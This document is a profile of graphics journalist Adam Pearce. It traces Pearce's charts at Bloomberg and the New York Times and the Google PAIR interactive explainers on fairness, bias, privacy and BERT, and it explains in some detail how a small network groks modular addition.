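# Adam Pearce: from graphics journalism to Google PAIR and Anthropic's interpretability team

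## Who is Adam Pearce, and what did they make as a graphics journalist?

Adam Pearce makes data graphics and interactive explanations of machine learning. They worked as a graphics reporter at Bloomberg and a graphics editor at The New York Times, then wrote explanatory articles on Google's People + AI Research (PAIR) team. They now appear as an author on research papers from Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models. The earliest firm date is March 2016, when Pearce covered a transit shutdown for Bloomberg, according to Digiday's *How Bloomberg's 20-person graphics team visualizes the news*. By October 24 they were at the Times, where FlowingData's *Ad spending for Clinton and Trump* (2016) credits them with a chart of campaign advertising. Neither article says when they started the job. Pearce left the Times late in 2018. Two visualization specialists, Fernanda Viégas and Martin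 Wattenberg, led PAIR together, according to Harvard SEAS's *Trailblazing visualization experts join Harvard faculty*.

### Some terms from machine learning

A neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through layers of simple arithmetic. Each unit in a layer (a "neuron") multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple function to the total. A common choice of function replaces any negative total with zero. For a unit with two inputs:

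a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)

With inputs 2 and 3, weights 0.5 and −1, and a constant of 4, the total is 1 − 3 + 4 = 2, so the unit passes 2, its activation, to the next layer. Activations change with every input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

Training is the process that sets the weights. Nobody picks them by hand. A training program runs the network on examples, measures how wrong the answers are with a single number called the loss (L), works out how L would change if each weight moved a little, and then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers L:

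w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is the step size, and the program repeats the update many times. A language model is a neural network trained this way to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text.

Interpretability is research into what happens inside a trained network. Researchers with access to a large language model can print out every weight and activation, but there are billions of weights, and the printout does not show which of them matter to a given answer, or why. Part of the difficulty is therefore how to display the data, a problem somewhat like the one a newspaper's graphics desk faces with a large data set.

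### What a graphics editor does, and what D3 is

A graphics editor reports as well as draws. Tim Wallace, who held that title at the Times, made visual stories "on whatever topic the news dictates", according to SatSummit's *Tim Wallace*. Sometimes graphics journalists have to collect the data themselves. Larry Buchanan, also a graphics journalist at the Times, mentions in Columbia Journalism School's *Larry Buchanan* that he watched and categorized all 1,150 episodes of one television programme.

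Much of Pearce's work used D3, a JavaScript library for drawing data graphics in web browsers. The name is short for Data-Driven Documents, as Donohue and Roth note in a tutorial on web maps. D3's developer, Mike Bostock, also worked at the Times, which used the library for maps of the 2012 election results, according to Geography Realm's *Making Maps with D3*.

D3's central idea is to match each row of a table to a shape on the page. The programmer supplies the table and writes rules that set each shape's position, size or colour from the values in its row. In one of the D3 examples that Pearce (2017) gathered in a public code file, each row becomes one arc of a donut chart. When the table changes, D3 sorts the shapes into those that enter, those that stay and those that leave, and the programmer can animate each group separately so that readers can follow the change. The same method works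 when the table holds a model's output and the reader changes it.

### Bloomberg and the price of a ride

On March 16, 2016, Washington's Metro closed for 29 hours of safety checks, leaving 700,000 people looking for another way to work. Bloomberg's graphics team responded with "Virtual Gridlock", three maps of the commute between 7:30 and 10:30 a.m. Public data existed for the maps of road traffic and available bike-share bikes. The third map showed Uber's surge pricing, which raises fares when ride requests exceed the number of drivers. There was no surge data to download because Uber showed prices only to people asking for a ride.

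Pearce and a colleague, David Ingold, requested dozens of rides by hand from 20 addresses over four hours and recorded how high the price climbed, Digiday reported. Ingold called the method "low-tech and primitive" but thought readers would not care, because they wanted the story. He also argued that the work made commercial sense, because it is easier to compete when nobody else has the data.

The map's data was coarse. Dozens of requests across 20 addresses leave perhaps a handful of readings for each address, and the surge could vary only within a narrow range because Uber had capped it at 3.9 times the base fare for the day, according to Fortune's *Here's What Uber and Lyft Are Doing During D.C.'s Historic Metro Shutdown* (2016). The map still showed spikes in popular residential areas, mostly in the city's northwest and in Arlington, as Technical.ly noted, but those spikes don't represent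 the whole city. Fares rarely got very high, according to Washingtonian's *See How Often Uber's Surge Pricing Hits Every Neighborhood in DC*, because more drivers went out, riders shared cars and many people stayed at home.

Pearce also made "Who Marries Whom?" at Bloomberg with Dorothy Gambrell. It won bronze in the interactive category of an awards list, *2016 – The Winners*. Neural Network Playground, by Daniel Smilkov and Shan Carter, received an honourable mention in the same category. Carter later became a co-author of Pearce's at Anthropic.

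### Three charts from the 2018 diary

Pearce's graphics at the Times covered subjects in the news. In November 2017, he and Alicia Parlapiano made a scrolling piece that went through every change in the House Republicans' tax bill, with a stacked bar chart behind the text to give a sense of scale (FlowingData, 2017). A long 2018 piece on the New York subway showed how one late train delays the trains behind it and leaves little chance to recover. It began with simpler figures that prepared the reader for a view of the whole system at the end, a structure highlighted in FlowingData's *Subway delays visually explained* (2018). FlowingData's *Best Data Visualization Projects of 2018* named the piece a runner-up for best statistical explainer.

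Pearce's note on the subway piece in the *2018 Chart Diary* is only six words long ("Hard to sum this one up…"), but most of the other notes are much fuller. The diary is a blog post on the year's charts that follows similar posts for 2016 and 2017. It includes failed drafts and complaints that arrived after publication.

One diary entry is about income mobility. A team that included the economists Raj Chetty and Nathaniel Hendren had linked census data on race to tax records from 1989 to 2015, which let them compare children's adult incomes with those of their parents. They found that Black Americans from well-off families were much more likely than white Americans to fall behind, according to Opportunity Insights' *The massive new study on race and economic mobility in America explained*. Two colleagues made most of the charts for the Times, and Pearce joined as what the diary calls "an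 expert dot animator".

The first version used SVG, which slows down with thousands of shapes because the browser keeps a separate object for each one. The team then tried canvas, where the browser paints pixels, with dots that moved along the bands of a flow diagram. To show more dots, they rewrote the animation in regl, a library that draws with the computer's graphics processor. The final version used 10,000 dots to show 10 data points, which Pearce thought was probably the worst ratio of data to ink in anything they had made.

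A reader wrote to complain about how long the animation took to watch. Pearce made a static version that used some of the reader's suggestions, and judged it denser in information but weaker in impact. His impression and one email don't establish what readers understood, but there is a trade-off: the crowd of dots makes a proportion vivid, while readers have to wait for a number that a bar could show at once.

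Pearce's stock-market piece, "Selling Low and Buying High Can Beat the Market", also dealt with the problem of making users wait. The diary does not give its place of publication. After share prices dipped in February 2018, Pearce kept seeing comments that stocks were "on sale", and wondered whether buying after a dip pays better than selling. A trading simulator that Elliot Bentley had built for The Wall Street Journal the year before came close to answering this, but users had to type a number into a box and sit through an animation to see the effect of a different trading threshold.

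Pearce turned the animation off and drew the results for all the thresholds together as a series of heatmaps, grids in which colour stands for a number. Suppose the rule is to sell after a fall of x percent and buy back after a rise of y percent. One run of a simulator gives the return for one pair (x, y). With 20 values of each, a heatmap can show the returns for all 400 pairs in one picture. Someone who has found one profitable rule by trial cannot tell whether it is sound or lucky. The heatmap helps them judge by showing the results of similar rules, because a broad patch of good returns is better evidence of a sound rule than a single profitable cell surrounded by losses. Pearce later laid out a grid of trained neural networks in much the same way.

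The reader could also drag a slider to change the dates. This made the program sluggish, so Pearce stored results it had already computed, in code they described as "pretty ugly". Pearce made the rough draft in an evening, and polishing it took longer.

The third chart, made for the live forecast of the 2018 House elections, never ran. Pearce needed to show both the likely balance of power and the uncertainty in each of the 435 races. They tried a lava lamp, a bouncing histogram, a grid of needles and a grid of every race, then stacked the races that each party was favoured to win. The stack was too tall, so they squeezed each race into a line one pixel high that spanned its range of possible outcomes. But the lines then touched, readers could not have told that each one was a seat, and the closest races, which mattered most, were hard to make out in the middle.

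Pearce solved this by bending the stack into an arc. For example, if each line were one pixel thick, a flat stack of 435 lines would be 435 pixels high. A half-circle of the same height would have a rim of π × 435, or about 1,367 pixels, so each race would get a little over three pixels at its outer end. The arc also put the closest races at the top, and the border between the parties tilted towards the weaker side, like the needle on the dial that the Times placed at the head of the page.

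"I thought it was great," Pearce wrote, but there were too many bewildered looks in the office and the team cut it. Pearce does not explain the bewilderment in the diary. One weakness is that a lead of 230 seats to 205, which is enough to control the House, would move the border on a half-circle only about five degrees from vertical.

### Whether readers use interactive graphics

The stock-market entry also contains Pearce's clearest statement about the medium, made when prominent people at the Times had grown wary of interaction. The graphics desk had once relied on sliders, tabs and steppers (buttons that move a reader through a sequence). Archie Tse, the deputy graphics editor, said in a talk called *Why We Are Doing Fewer Interactives*, quoted on The Mario Blog, that readers were not reaching all of the content because "Readers just want to scroll."

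Gregor Aisch, another Times graphics editor, mentioned in a conference talk that about 85% of readers had not clicked the buttons of a popular interactive, according to FlowingData's *Interactive visualization is still alive*. As other people repeated the figure, it became a claim that 85% of the newspaper's online visitors ignored interactive infographics altogether. Aisch (2017) corrected this in *In Defense of Interactive Graphics*, explaining that the measurement covered one prominent button in each of a couple of graphics from 2015, and that readers who did not press it had not necessarily ignored the graphic.

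Aisch advised against hiding crucial information behind a click, but recommended still making interactive features for the 15% of readers who do click. Those readers had used the pop-up labels in a graphic on European elections to check party affiliations and results, and found a record number of errors. In early 2016 the desk had also published a calculator for the Republican primaries that simulated 100 random outcomes under each state's rules for awarding delegates, with sliders so readers could try their own scenarios. Aisch thought this kind of openness might help rebuild trust in journalism.

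The passage, which Pearce wrote in 2018, reads like a reply to Aisch, though Pearce did not mention Aisch or the 85%. Pearce granted that people click less than designers like to imagine and that phones are a severe constraint. At Bloomberg, roughly half the graphics team's traffic had come from mobile devices. But Pearce argued that graphics desks were not exploiting the medium if readers who wanted to examine a model had to download an IPython Notebook, a file of code and results that is of little use to non-programmers.

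Pearce and Aisch largely agree on the principle. Pearce's complaint is that newsrooms seldom acted on it. The 85% figure cannot settle the matter, because a click count does not measure what the people who clicked learned, or how well everyone else understood the static chart. Pearce offered no usage figures.

Pearce was willing to remove interaction. For a chart of LeBron James's playoff record, they first showed players' names only when the reader pointed at a circle, found this "super frustrating to use", and printed all the names on the chart. They had also written graph-scroll, a small D3 tool that replaces steppers with scrolling. It was the most popular project on their GitHub account in February 2017.

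### Leaving the Times, and the public accounts

The last entries of the diary place Pearce's departure from the New York Times after the November 2018 midterms. Writing about a graphic of the close and contested results in Arizona, Georgia and Florida, Pearce says they knew it would be their last breaking-news piece. In the final entry, on new signals for the 7 train, Pearce hopes to make more train charts and adds that people are harder to reach without the words "I'm calling from the New York Times." The diary does not name Pearce's next employer.

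Pearce's site, roadtolarissa.com, has the diaries and personal projects, including grids of every way teams could qualify for a video-game tournament. Pearce's code is on GitHub under the name 1wheel, and they have posted on Twitter as @adamrpearce. The 1wheel name also appears on Observable, a site for notebooks whose code runs in the browser. *Adam Pearce's notebooks* has entries there from 2018 to 2020, including one on how changing the colours of a heatmap affects how people read it. Pearce also continued to chart forecasts. FlowingData lists their chart comparing the correlations inside two election models, from FiveThirtyEight and The Economist, which took similar inputs but produced different forecasts.

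Pearce brought some of the newsroom tools to Google. Pearce (2016) wrote *swoopy-drag*, which lets designers drag labels into place on D3 charts and records each label's position to the nearest pixel. The same file, with its 2016 copyright line, is in a copy of "Hidden Bias", one of PAIR's series of interactive articles called AI Explorables.

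## What did Pearce's Google explainers teach, and how?

Viégas and Wattenberg founded PAIR, the Google team behind the AI Explorables, with Jess Holbrook, a user-experience researcher, according to Google's *Fernanda Viégas puts people at the heart of AI*. Dixon and Terry write in *Responsible AI at Google Research* that the team launched in 2017. Besides the Explorables, PAIR writes a guidebook for designers and builds software for inspecting models. Viégas gave Google Flights as an example of the guidebook in use. Users did not know whether to trust an alert that it was the right time to buy, so the designers added a chart of the fare over the past few months.

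Pearce (2020), then "Data Visualization Engineer, PAIR", announced the Explorables on May 7 in *Go hands-on with interactive AI visualizations*. Pearce wrote that AI systems help decide who gets a loan and sometimes go wrong, but that researchers explain the failures in "dense papers filled with formulas". The series was for people who have never studied AI but still need to ask critical questions about it. Pearce promised further articles on feedback loops, interpretability and privacy. Articles on interpretability and privacy followed, but none of the 15 essays listed in Google PAIR's *Big ideas in machine learning, simply explained* is mainly about feedback loops.

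The name goes back to the interface designer Bret Victor. In *Explorable Explanations*, Victor (2011) described an active reader as someone who considers alternatives, tests general claims on specific examples and doubts the author. He complained that a typical book or website displays only the author's argument. In *GAN Lab*, Kahng, Thorat and colleagues (2018) credited Victor with coining the term. Viégas and Wattenberg co-authored that paper, so two of PAIR's founders knew the idea before the series began.

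### Measuring Fairness

Google PAIR's *Measuring Fairness*, which Pearce wrote in May 2020, is about an imaginary medical test. Small human silhouettes stand for the patients, about half of whom are sick. A model scores each person on how likely they are to have the disease and marks everyone above a threshold as positive. Before comparing groups of patients, Pearce lets readers adjust the threshold with a slider. Lowering it flags more of the sick but also more of the healthy.

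As the slider moves, Pearce follows both the share of sick people who test positive, called recall, and the share of positive results that are right. A hospital with a simple follow-up test would care more about recall, because the follow-up can catch false alarms. If the treatment uses a scarce drug, the hospital has more reason to care whether each positive is right.

Pearce then splits the patients into children and adults. The children have a higher base rate, meaning a larger share of them are sick. To illustrate with numbers that are not Pearce's, suppose 60 of 100 children and 30 of 100 adults are sick. In both groups, the test catches 90% of the sick and wrongly flags 10% of the well.

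| | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Sick people | 60 | 30 |
| Well people | 40 | 70 |
| Sick people who test positive | 54 | 27 |
| Well people who test positive | 4 | 7 |
| Positive results that are right | 54 of 58 (93%) | 27 of 34 (79%) |

The test is equally accurate at both ages, but a positive result is less likely to be correct for an adult, because a larger share of adults are healthy and could be wrongly flagged as sick.

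If the hospital gives adults a stricter threshold, the test wrongly flags two adults instead of seven but misses three more sick ones. A positive result is then right for 24 of 26 adults (92%), about the same as for children. But the test catches only 80% of sick adults, so it misses a sick adult twice as often as a sick child. Loosening the children's threshold instead would also leave sick people of one age more likely to be missed. If the test caught 58 of the 60 sick children and wrongly flagged 15 of the 40 well ones, a positive result would be right 79% of the time at both ages, but the test would catch 97% of sick children and 90% of sick adults.

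Each group has its own slider, so readers can discover this themselves. In the main text, Pearce calls the conflict inevitable whenever the base rates differ and the test is imperfect. That claim is too strong on its own, and a footnote qualifies it. The sliders only move thresholds along a fixed set of scores, which allows less freedom than setting the error rates directly. If the scores separate sick people from healthy people equally well in both groups, equal recall means equal false-alarm rates, and then the share of positive results that are correct has to differ.

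The reason is a short equation. Write p for the base rate, t for recall, f for the share of well people whom the test wrongly flags, and v for the share of positives that are right:

v / (1 − v) = [p / (1 − p)] × [t / f]

For the children this gives 1.5 × 9, or 13.5 correct positives for every wrong one. For the adults it gives about 3.9. To match v while keeping t at 90%, f has to differ between the groups. If the adults' test still caught 27 sick adults but wrongly flagged only two well ones, 27 of its 29 positives would be correct, the same 93% as for the children. The hospital would need a better test for adults to do this. It could also make the two measures match by using a worse test for the children, though that would benefit nobody. With 14 false alarms instead of 4, a positive would be right for 54 of 68 children, or 79%.

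The third measure in the footnote, the share of well people who test negative, is 1 − f, so it matches across the groups only when f does. The only other quantity in the equation besides t, f and v is the base rate, p, so if those three match, the base rates must match too. (The exception is a test with no false alarms, because every positive is then right whatever the base rate.) Google PAIR put a last diagram under the footnote, where readers can drag the error rates and base rates to try to make all three measures match.

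Pearce advises choosing the measure that suits the use. If treatment is riskier for children, for example, the test should probably be less aggressive with them. Pearce also concedes that these academic, mathematical measures leave out much of what people ordinarily mean by fairness, and that different thresholds for different groups may not be acceptable in some settings.

### Hidden Bias

Google PAIR's *Hidden Bias*, also by Pearce and from the same month, shows why a model can still treat groups differently when it isn't told who belongs to which. The reader plays a college admissions officer who has to predict applicants' college grades from simulated data. The first prediction, that students will get the same grades as in high school, is usually too high. A model trained on past students learns to correct for the drop without information about its cause.

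The same ability does harm when the past was unfair. Suppose a sexist culture at the college led to lower grades for women. A model trained on those records predicts lower grades for women even after the culture improves. Deleting the gender column may not help, because the model can infer gender from other columns, such as a list of school sports teams.

Pearce's announcement said that hiding gender can sometimes increase bias, but the article demonstrates the effect with household income. In its example, an alumni interviewer rates applicants accurately except for a bias against those from poorer homes, and income has no effect on college grades. If the interviewer rates poorer students 0.4 grade points too low (an invented figure), a model with income data learns that these students do 0.4 better than their ratings and adds the difference back. Without that data, the model must give the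 same prediction to a richer and a poorer applicant who are both rated 3.0, even though the poorer one is really a 3.4 student.

So the remedy depends on where the bias is. In the income example, the college grades are fair and reveal the bad ratings. In the gender example, the grades are biased, so a model can match them closely and still be unfair. Adding gender back as an input would not fix that. Pearce similarly says that correcting for bias is hard where unbiased data is limited.

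### What a language model fills in

Pearce used a real model instead of simulated data in *What Have Language Models Learned?*, which Google PAIR published in July 2021. The model was BERT, an early language model that learned by predicting randomly hidden words in sentences from Wikipedia and books. Readers type a sentence with a blank. BERT gives a probability to each of the more than 30,000 words, word fragments and punctuation marks in its vocabulary, and the page shows the most likely words.

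BERT's predictions for a single sentence are hard to interpret. When the blank is a year of birth, its top predictions include 1800, 1900 and 2000 because round numbers are common in the text it learned from. Pearce therefore has BERT fill the same blank in two sentences that differ slightly, such as in a person's name, and compares the probabilities. The preference for round numbers raises the probability of "1900" in both sentences, so the comparison largely removes it and leaves the effect of the name.

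With this method, Pearce found that BERT predicts earlier birth years for Elsie than for Lauren, and more typically masculine jobs for Jim than for Jane. Pearce did not treat these as errors, because Elsies do tend to be older and women do hold a larger share of the jobs that BERT associates with feminine names. The harm comes when developers build other software on the model. Pearce argued that people would call a recruiter sexist for assuming that doctors are men, and that hiring software built carelessly on BERT might make the same assumption.

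One remedy is to change the training data. In 2020, researchers trained a version of BERT, called Zari, on extra sentences that replaced each gendered noun with its counterpart, such as "lady" with "gentleman". Zari gave "he" and "she" equal probability for both nurses and doctors. But the researchers had not swapped names, and Zari still linked masculine names with doctors almost as strongly as BERT did. Its handling of nonbinary gender did not change either. After other attempts to remove gender bias from models' representations, stereotypes that had disappeared on one measure still appeared on a slightly different one.

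Pearce concluded that looking for the actual harms a particular product could do, and fixing them there, is more useful than trying to remove bias from the whole model. Zari is good evidence that one broad repair leaves gaps, but Google PAIR offers no comparison to show that narrow repairs work better. Pearce also suggested that more capable models might do some of this work themselves, for example by showing users that a doctor's gender is uncertain and letting them override the assumption.

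In an appendix, Pearce tests how much history BERT has learned by putting a year at the start of each sentence. Between 1908 and 2018, the gap between "he" and "she" shrank by about the same amount for every job. Real occupations changed much less evenly, and some, such as accounting, went from mostly men to mostly women. The possible causes Pearce lists for this mismatch are too little training data, the size of the model and the crudeness of the method. The results describe BERT and Zari as of 2021 and are weak evidence of how a current model would fill the same blanks.

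### The other explorables

Several of the remaining articles are about privacy. Google PAIR's *How randomized response can help collect sensitive information responsibly* describes a survey on plagiarism in which each student secretly flips a coin. Those who flip heads must report plagiarism and the rest tell the truth, so anyone who reports plagiarism can attribute the answer to the coin. About half of the students who never plagiarized will say so, and doubling that number gives an estimate of how many never did. In a college of 200 where 120 students never plagiarized, the estimate would typically be off by about 5.5 percentage points. With 20,000 students and the same proportions, the error would be about half a point.

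Google PAIR's *Why Some Models Leak Data* starts with a soccer pitch coloured by which team would reach a loose ball first. The colours reveal roughly where each player is standing. Pearce and Ellen Jiang then relabel the same 22 data points as salaries, and the map reveals the salary of the newest man at the company. Differential privacy reduces such leaks by limiting how much one example can change the model during training and by adding random noise. In *Can a Model Be Differentially Private and Fair?*, Pearce shows that this makes models less accurate on rare cases. A private model struggles to learn handwritten 1s that slant to the left because the data contains few of them, even though they are no harder to read than other 1s. *How Federated Learning Protects Privacy* explains how phones can train a shared spam filter without uploading anyone's messages. Each phone disguises its contribution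 with random numbers that cancel out in the total.

Other Google PAIR articles show how much results depend on the choice of measure. In *Measuring Diversity*, the best selection of shapes changes when the reader minimizes the worst miss from a set of targets instead of the average miss. *Are Model Predictions Probabilities?* gives the example of a forecast of a 50% chance of rain every day. In a place where it rains on half the days, this forecast is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding when to carry an umbrella. *From Confidently Incorrect Models to Humble Ensembles* shows that a model trained only on digits can label a shoe a "2" with full confidence, and that averaging several models lowers that confidence.

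Google PAIR's *Searching for Unintended Biases With Saliency* is more sceptical about its subject. A saliency map marks the pixels that most affect a model's prediction. The maps help expose a model that had learned to detect a watermark instead of cats, but they help less when only half of the cat photos in training had the watermark. Another model relied on the animal's colour, but its maps highlighted the face and body, as a sound model's might. The article warns that the maps could do more harm than good in such a case. The last of the series with Pearce's byline is *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023), about grokking, a network's sudden and late change from memorizing to answering unseen cases correctly.

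| Date | Article | Pearce's co-authors |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | *Measuring Fairness* | None |
| May 2020 | *Hidden Bias* | None |
| September 2020 | *How randomized response can help collect sensitive information responsibly* | Ellen Jiang |
| December 2020 | *Why Some Models Leak Data* | Ellen Jiang |
| March 2021 | *Measuring Diversity* | Dylan Baker, Ellen Jiang, Meg Mitchell, Timnit Gebru |
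| July 2021 | *What Have Language Models Learned?* | None |
| January 2022 | *Can a Model Be Differentially Private and Fair?* | None |
| March 2022 | *Are Model Predictions Probabilities?* | Nithum Thain, Jasper Snoek, Mahima Pushkarna |
| November 2022 | *How Federated Learning Protects Privacy* | Nicole Mitchell |
| December 2022 | *Searching for Unintended Biases With Saliency* | Astrid Bertrand, Nithum Thain |
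| March 2023 | *From Confidently Incorrect Models to Humble Ensembles* | Nithum Thain, Jasper Snoek, Balaji Lakshminarayanan |
| August 2023 | *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* | Asma Ghandeharioun, Nada Hussein, Nithum Thain, Martin Wattenberg, Lucas Dixon |

At least 12 of the 15 essays therefore have Pearce's name on them. Dylan Baker wrote Google PAIR's *Datasets Have Worldviews* and thanked Pearce for help.

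Wattenberg co-wrote only one of the 12 articles, the one on grokking, and Viégas co-wrote none. Both are thanked for their "help" in the credits of eight others. Wattenberg is also thanked in the federated learning article and Viégas in the grokking article, while neither is named in the credits of the saliency and ensembles articles. The credits don't describe the help, so they can't show how much either founder shaped the text or the graphics.

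### Do interactive articles help readers learn?

The series is based on the assumption that people understand a model better when they can change it. Kahng and colleagues made the same assumption for GAN Lab, which lets beginners train a small model in the browser to generate points in a pattern such as a ring. They supported the assumption with scenarios of how people might use the tool, which don't measure learning. Interactive lessons on fairness did improve students' understanding in one business-school course, though that result may not carry over to someone reading a web page alone.

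No controlled study appears to have tested Pearce's explorables. The newsroom arguments over clicks were about whether readers use interactive features at all, so they can't substitute for such a study. To test "Measuring Fairness" directly, researchers could give one group the sliders and another the same text with static charts, then ask both groups to explain why a positive result means less for an adult.

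## How does the grokking article explain what a network learned?

"Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?" opens with the concern that large language models seem to understand a great deal but may only be repeating pieces of their training text. Pearce and colleagues studied the question in a network small enough to show in full. The network does modular addition, or clock arithmetic. It adds two numbers and gives the remainder after dividing by 67, so 60 + 10 gives 3. There are 67 × 67 = 4,489 possible pairs. They trained the network on a random share of these and used the rest to test whether it had learned a rule that works for pairs outside its training data.

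The network fits its training pairs thousands of steps before its test accuracy climbs abruptly. Alethea Power and colleagues first reported this effect and named it grokking.

### Waves in the weights

The network has 24 neurons. Each neuron i has an input weight uᵢ for every number from 0 to 66 and an output weight vᵢ for every possible answer, which makes 24 × 67 × 2 = 3,216 weights. To add a and b, the network computes a score for each candidate answer c and picks the highest:

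score(c) = Σᵢ max(0, uᵢ(a) + uᵢ(b)) · vᵢ(c)

The page draws all the weights as a heatmap below a chart of the network's progress. Moving the mouse along the chart changes the heatmap to match that moment in training. The weights look like noise at first, but they form waves as test accuracy rises. By the end, each neuron's weights go up and down several times across the inputs from 0 to 66.

Waves make sense for a sum that wraps around, but seeing them doesn't explain how the network adds or why training moved away from a solution that already fitted the training pairs. The article addresses these two questions separately, using an easier task for the second.

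### Why training moves away from memorizing

In the easier task, each input is a random string of 30 ones and zeros. The network has to predict whether the first three digits contain an odd number of ones, a problem known as sparse parity. The other 27 digits don't affect the answer, so the researchers knew in advance that a good solution's weights on them should be close to zero.

The network trains on a fixed set of 1,200 strings. The first three digits have only eight combinations, so each appears about 150 times, enough to reveal the rule. But no single digit helps, because whatever the first digit is, the count is as likely to be odd as even. With over a billion possible strings, almost every training string is unique, so the network can also fit them one by one using the irrelevant digits. It does this first, with large weights spread over all 30 inputs.

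Training then has two goals, to lower the loss and to keep the weights small. The second goal is weight decay, a penalty that pushes weights towards zero:

total = loss + λ · Σ|w|

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. Once the network fits the training strings, little loss remains, so most further improvement comes from shrinking the weights. The true rule needs fewer large weights than memorizing does, so training gradually moves towards it. Pearce and colleagues found that the training loss rises slightly just before the network generalizes, in exchange for smaller weights.

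Most of the weights shift gradually from the memorizing solution to the general one, but accuracy jumps when weight decay removes the last weights on the distracting digits.

The |w| penalty made the picture cleaner because its pull stays the same however small a weight gets, so it takes useless weights all the way to zero. The more common penalty, w², pulls less as a weight shrinks, and on this task it left redundant neurons behind.

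The team trained over a thousand networks on the parity task with different settings, including nine networks for each setting because training is noisy. They displayed the results in a grid, much like Pearce's earlier heatmaps of stock-trading rules. With too little weight decay, the networks memorize the training data and never generalize. With more, they memorize first and generalize later. With still more, training and test loss fall together, and with too much, the networks learn nothing. Grokking therefore happens only within a limited range of settings, and it can also disappear when the network or the training set is the wrong size. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) reports the same failures at both extremes of weight decay, according to the summary in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026).

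### Addition with five neurons

To make modular addition easier for a new network to learn, the team placed the numbers 0 to 66 evenly around a circle. The number n sits at angle nω, where ω = 2π/67, or about 5.4 degrees, and the network receives its coordinates, cos(nω) and sin(nω). With these inputs, five neurons were enough for perfect accuracy. Each neuron has two input weights and two output weights, so training set only 20 parameters.

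A neuron's two input weights can be drawn as an arrow. After training, the five neurons' arrows had roughly equal lengths and pointed about 72 degrees apart. The output weights also gave five arrows, but the angle from one to the next was twice as large, putting them at 0, 144, 288, 72 and 216 degrees. Joining their tips in that order draws a five-pointed star.

The doubling is needed because adding the arrows for two numbers gives an arrow along the line halfway between them, so its angle is half the answer's angle. For 1 + 0, the arrow points to 2.7 degrees. For 34 + 34, which is also 1 on this clock, it points in the opposite direction, to 182.7 degrees. Doubling these angles gives 5.4 and 365.4 degrees, which are both the position of the number 1. A purely linear network can't do this, because reversing its input reverses its output. The neurons need a function that treats x and −x at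 least partly alike.

Squaring does this exactly. The article's appendix swaps max(0, x) for x², an idea it takes from Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, and proves that the result is always right. With N neurons numbered from 0 and θ = 2π/N, the score for answer c is:

score(c) = Σᵢ [cos(aω − iθ) + cos(bω − iθ)]² · cos(cω − 2iθ)

The square bracket holds what neuron i receives from the two numbers, and the last cosine is its output weight for c. A standard identity turns the sum in the bracket into a product:

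cos(aω − iθ) + cos(bω − iθ) = 2 cos((a − b)ω/2) · cos((a + b)ω/2 − iθ)

Squaring the last cosine doubles its angle. Multiplying by the output weight then leaves three waves per neuron. Two of these still contain 2iθ or 4iθ, so across five neurons they spread evenly around the circle and add up to zero. In the third, the iθ terms cancel, so every neuron contributes the same amount:

score(c) = N · cos²((a − b)ω/2) · cos((a + b − c)ω)

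The squared factor is the same for every c, so it can't change which answer scores highest. The final cosine is largest when c equals a + b, plus or minus a multiple of 67.

The proof needs the squared factor to be above zero. It would be zero only if a and b were exactly opposite each other on the circle, and with an odd number of positions no two are. But some pairs are nearly opposite, such as a = 1 and b = 34. The factor is then only about 0.0005, so all the scores are tiny and the right answer, 35, scores only slightly higher than its neighbours.

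The construction is only approximate with max(0, x), the function the trained networks used. That function equals half of x plus half of |x|. The x part cancels across the five neurons, and the |x| part replaces x² with slightly less accuracy. For five evenly spaced neurons, the peak lands up to 1.5 degrees from the correct position. Neighbouring numbers are 5.4 degrees apart, so the one closest to the peak is still correct, but with a modulus of 150 some answers would be wrong.

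He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the resemblance in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*. They trained a 512-neuron network with max(0, x) to add modulo 23, then replaced that function without retraining. The network still got every answer right with x², but its accuracy fell to about 4%, the level of guessing, with x³, which keeps the sign of x. They also found the same doubling between input and output angles.

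### Finding the circles in the larger network

Nobody had built a circle into the 3,216-weight network, so the team had to look for one. They used a discrete Fourier transform, which splits a list of numbers into waves. For a neuron with input weights u(0) to u(66), it computes two totals for each frequency k from 1 to 33:

Aₖ = Σₙ u(n) cos(knω)  and  Bₖ = Σₙ u(n) sin(knω)

If the weights rise and fall seven times between 0 and 66, A₇ and B₇ are large and the other totals are small. The pair (A₇, B₇) can be drawn as an arrow, like the weights in the five-neuron network. Pearce and colleagues sorted the neurons by their strongest frequency and found groups at 4, 5, 7 and 26. Each group's arrows again formed a star when plotted. The group at frequency 7 suddenly formed its star after a short plateau at 45,000 steps, just as the test loss improved.

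Using several frequencies makes the right answer stand out. A single wave of frequency 1 scores 1 at the right answer and 0.996 next to it. Four equally strong waves with frequencies 4, 5, 7 and 26 add up to 4 at the right answer and to no more than 2.1 anywhere else. The network would need far larger weights to get such a margin from one low-frequency wave, and weight decay penalizes large weights.

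The frequencies also compensate for one another's weak spots. The numbers 1 and 34 nearly cancel at frequency 1, but their squared factor is 0.99 at frequency 4 and 0.67 at frequency 26. In a network with max(0, x), the factor isn't squared, so the weak spots are milder. Training can also produce other sets of frequencies, and the page has examples that readers can click through.

The match has limits. Training the two large weight matrices directly did not produce generalization, even with weight decay, so the team had to build at least one of them as a product of two smaller matrices. Periodic weights also don't guarantee a general solution. One small network, trained without weight decay, began to generalize and then went back to memorizing while its weights were still periodic.

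### The work it built on

*A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022) had described the trigonometric method a year earlier in a small transformer, the kind of network behind language models. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the full account. The network in that paper added numbers modulo 113 and relied on five frequencies. Removing any one of the five made its loss much worse, while removing everything else lowered the loss by 70%.

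Nanda and colleagues also used the frequencies to track progress that isn't visible in the accuracy curve. Their network memorized the training data during the first 1,400 passes. It built the rotation method between passes 1,400 and 9,400, while the test loss stayed flat. Weight decay then removed the memorized answers, and performance on unseen pairs jumped only in this last stage. This gradual progress agrees with the smooth change in weights that the article shows for the parity task.

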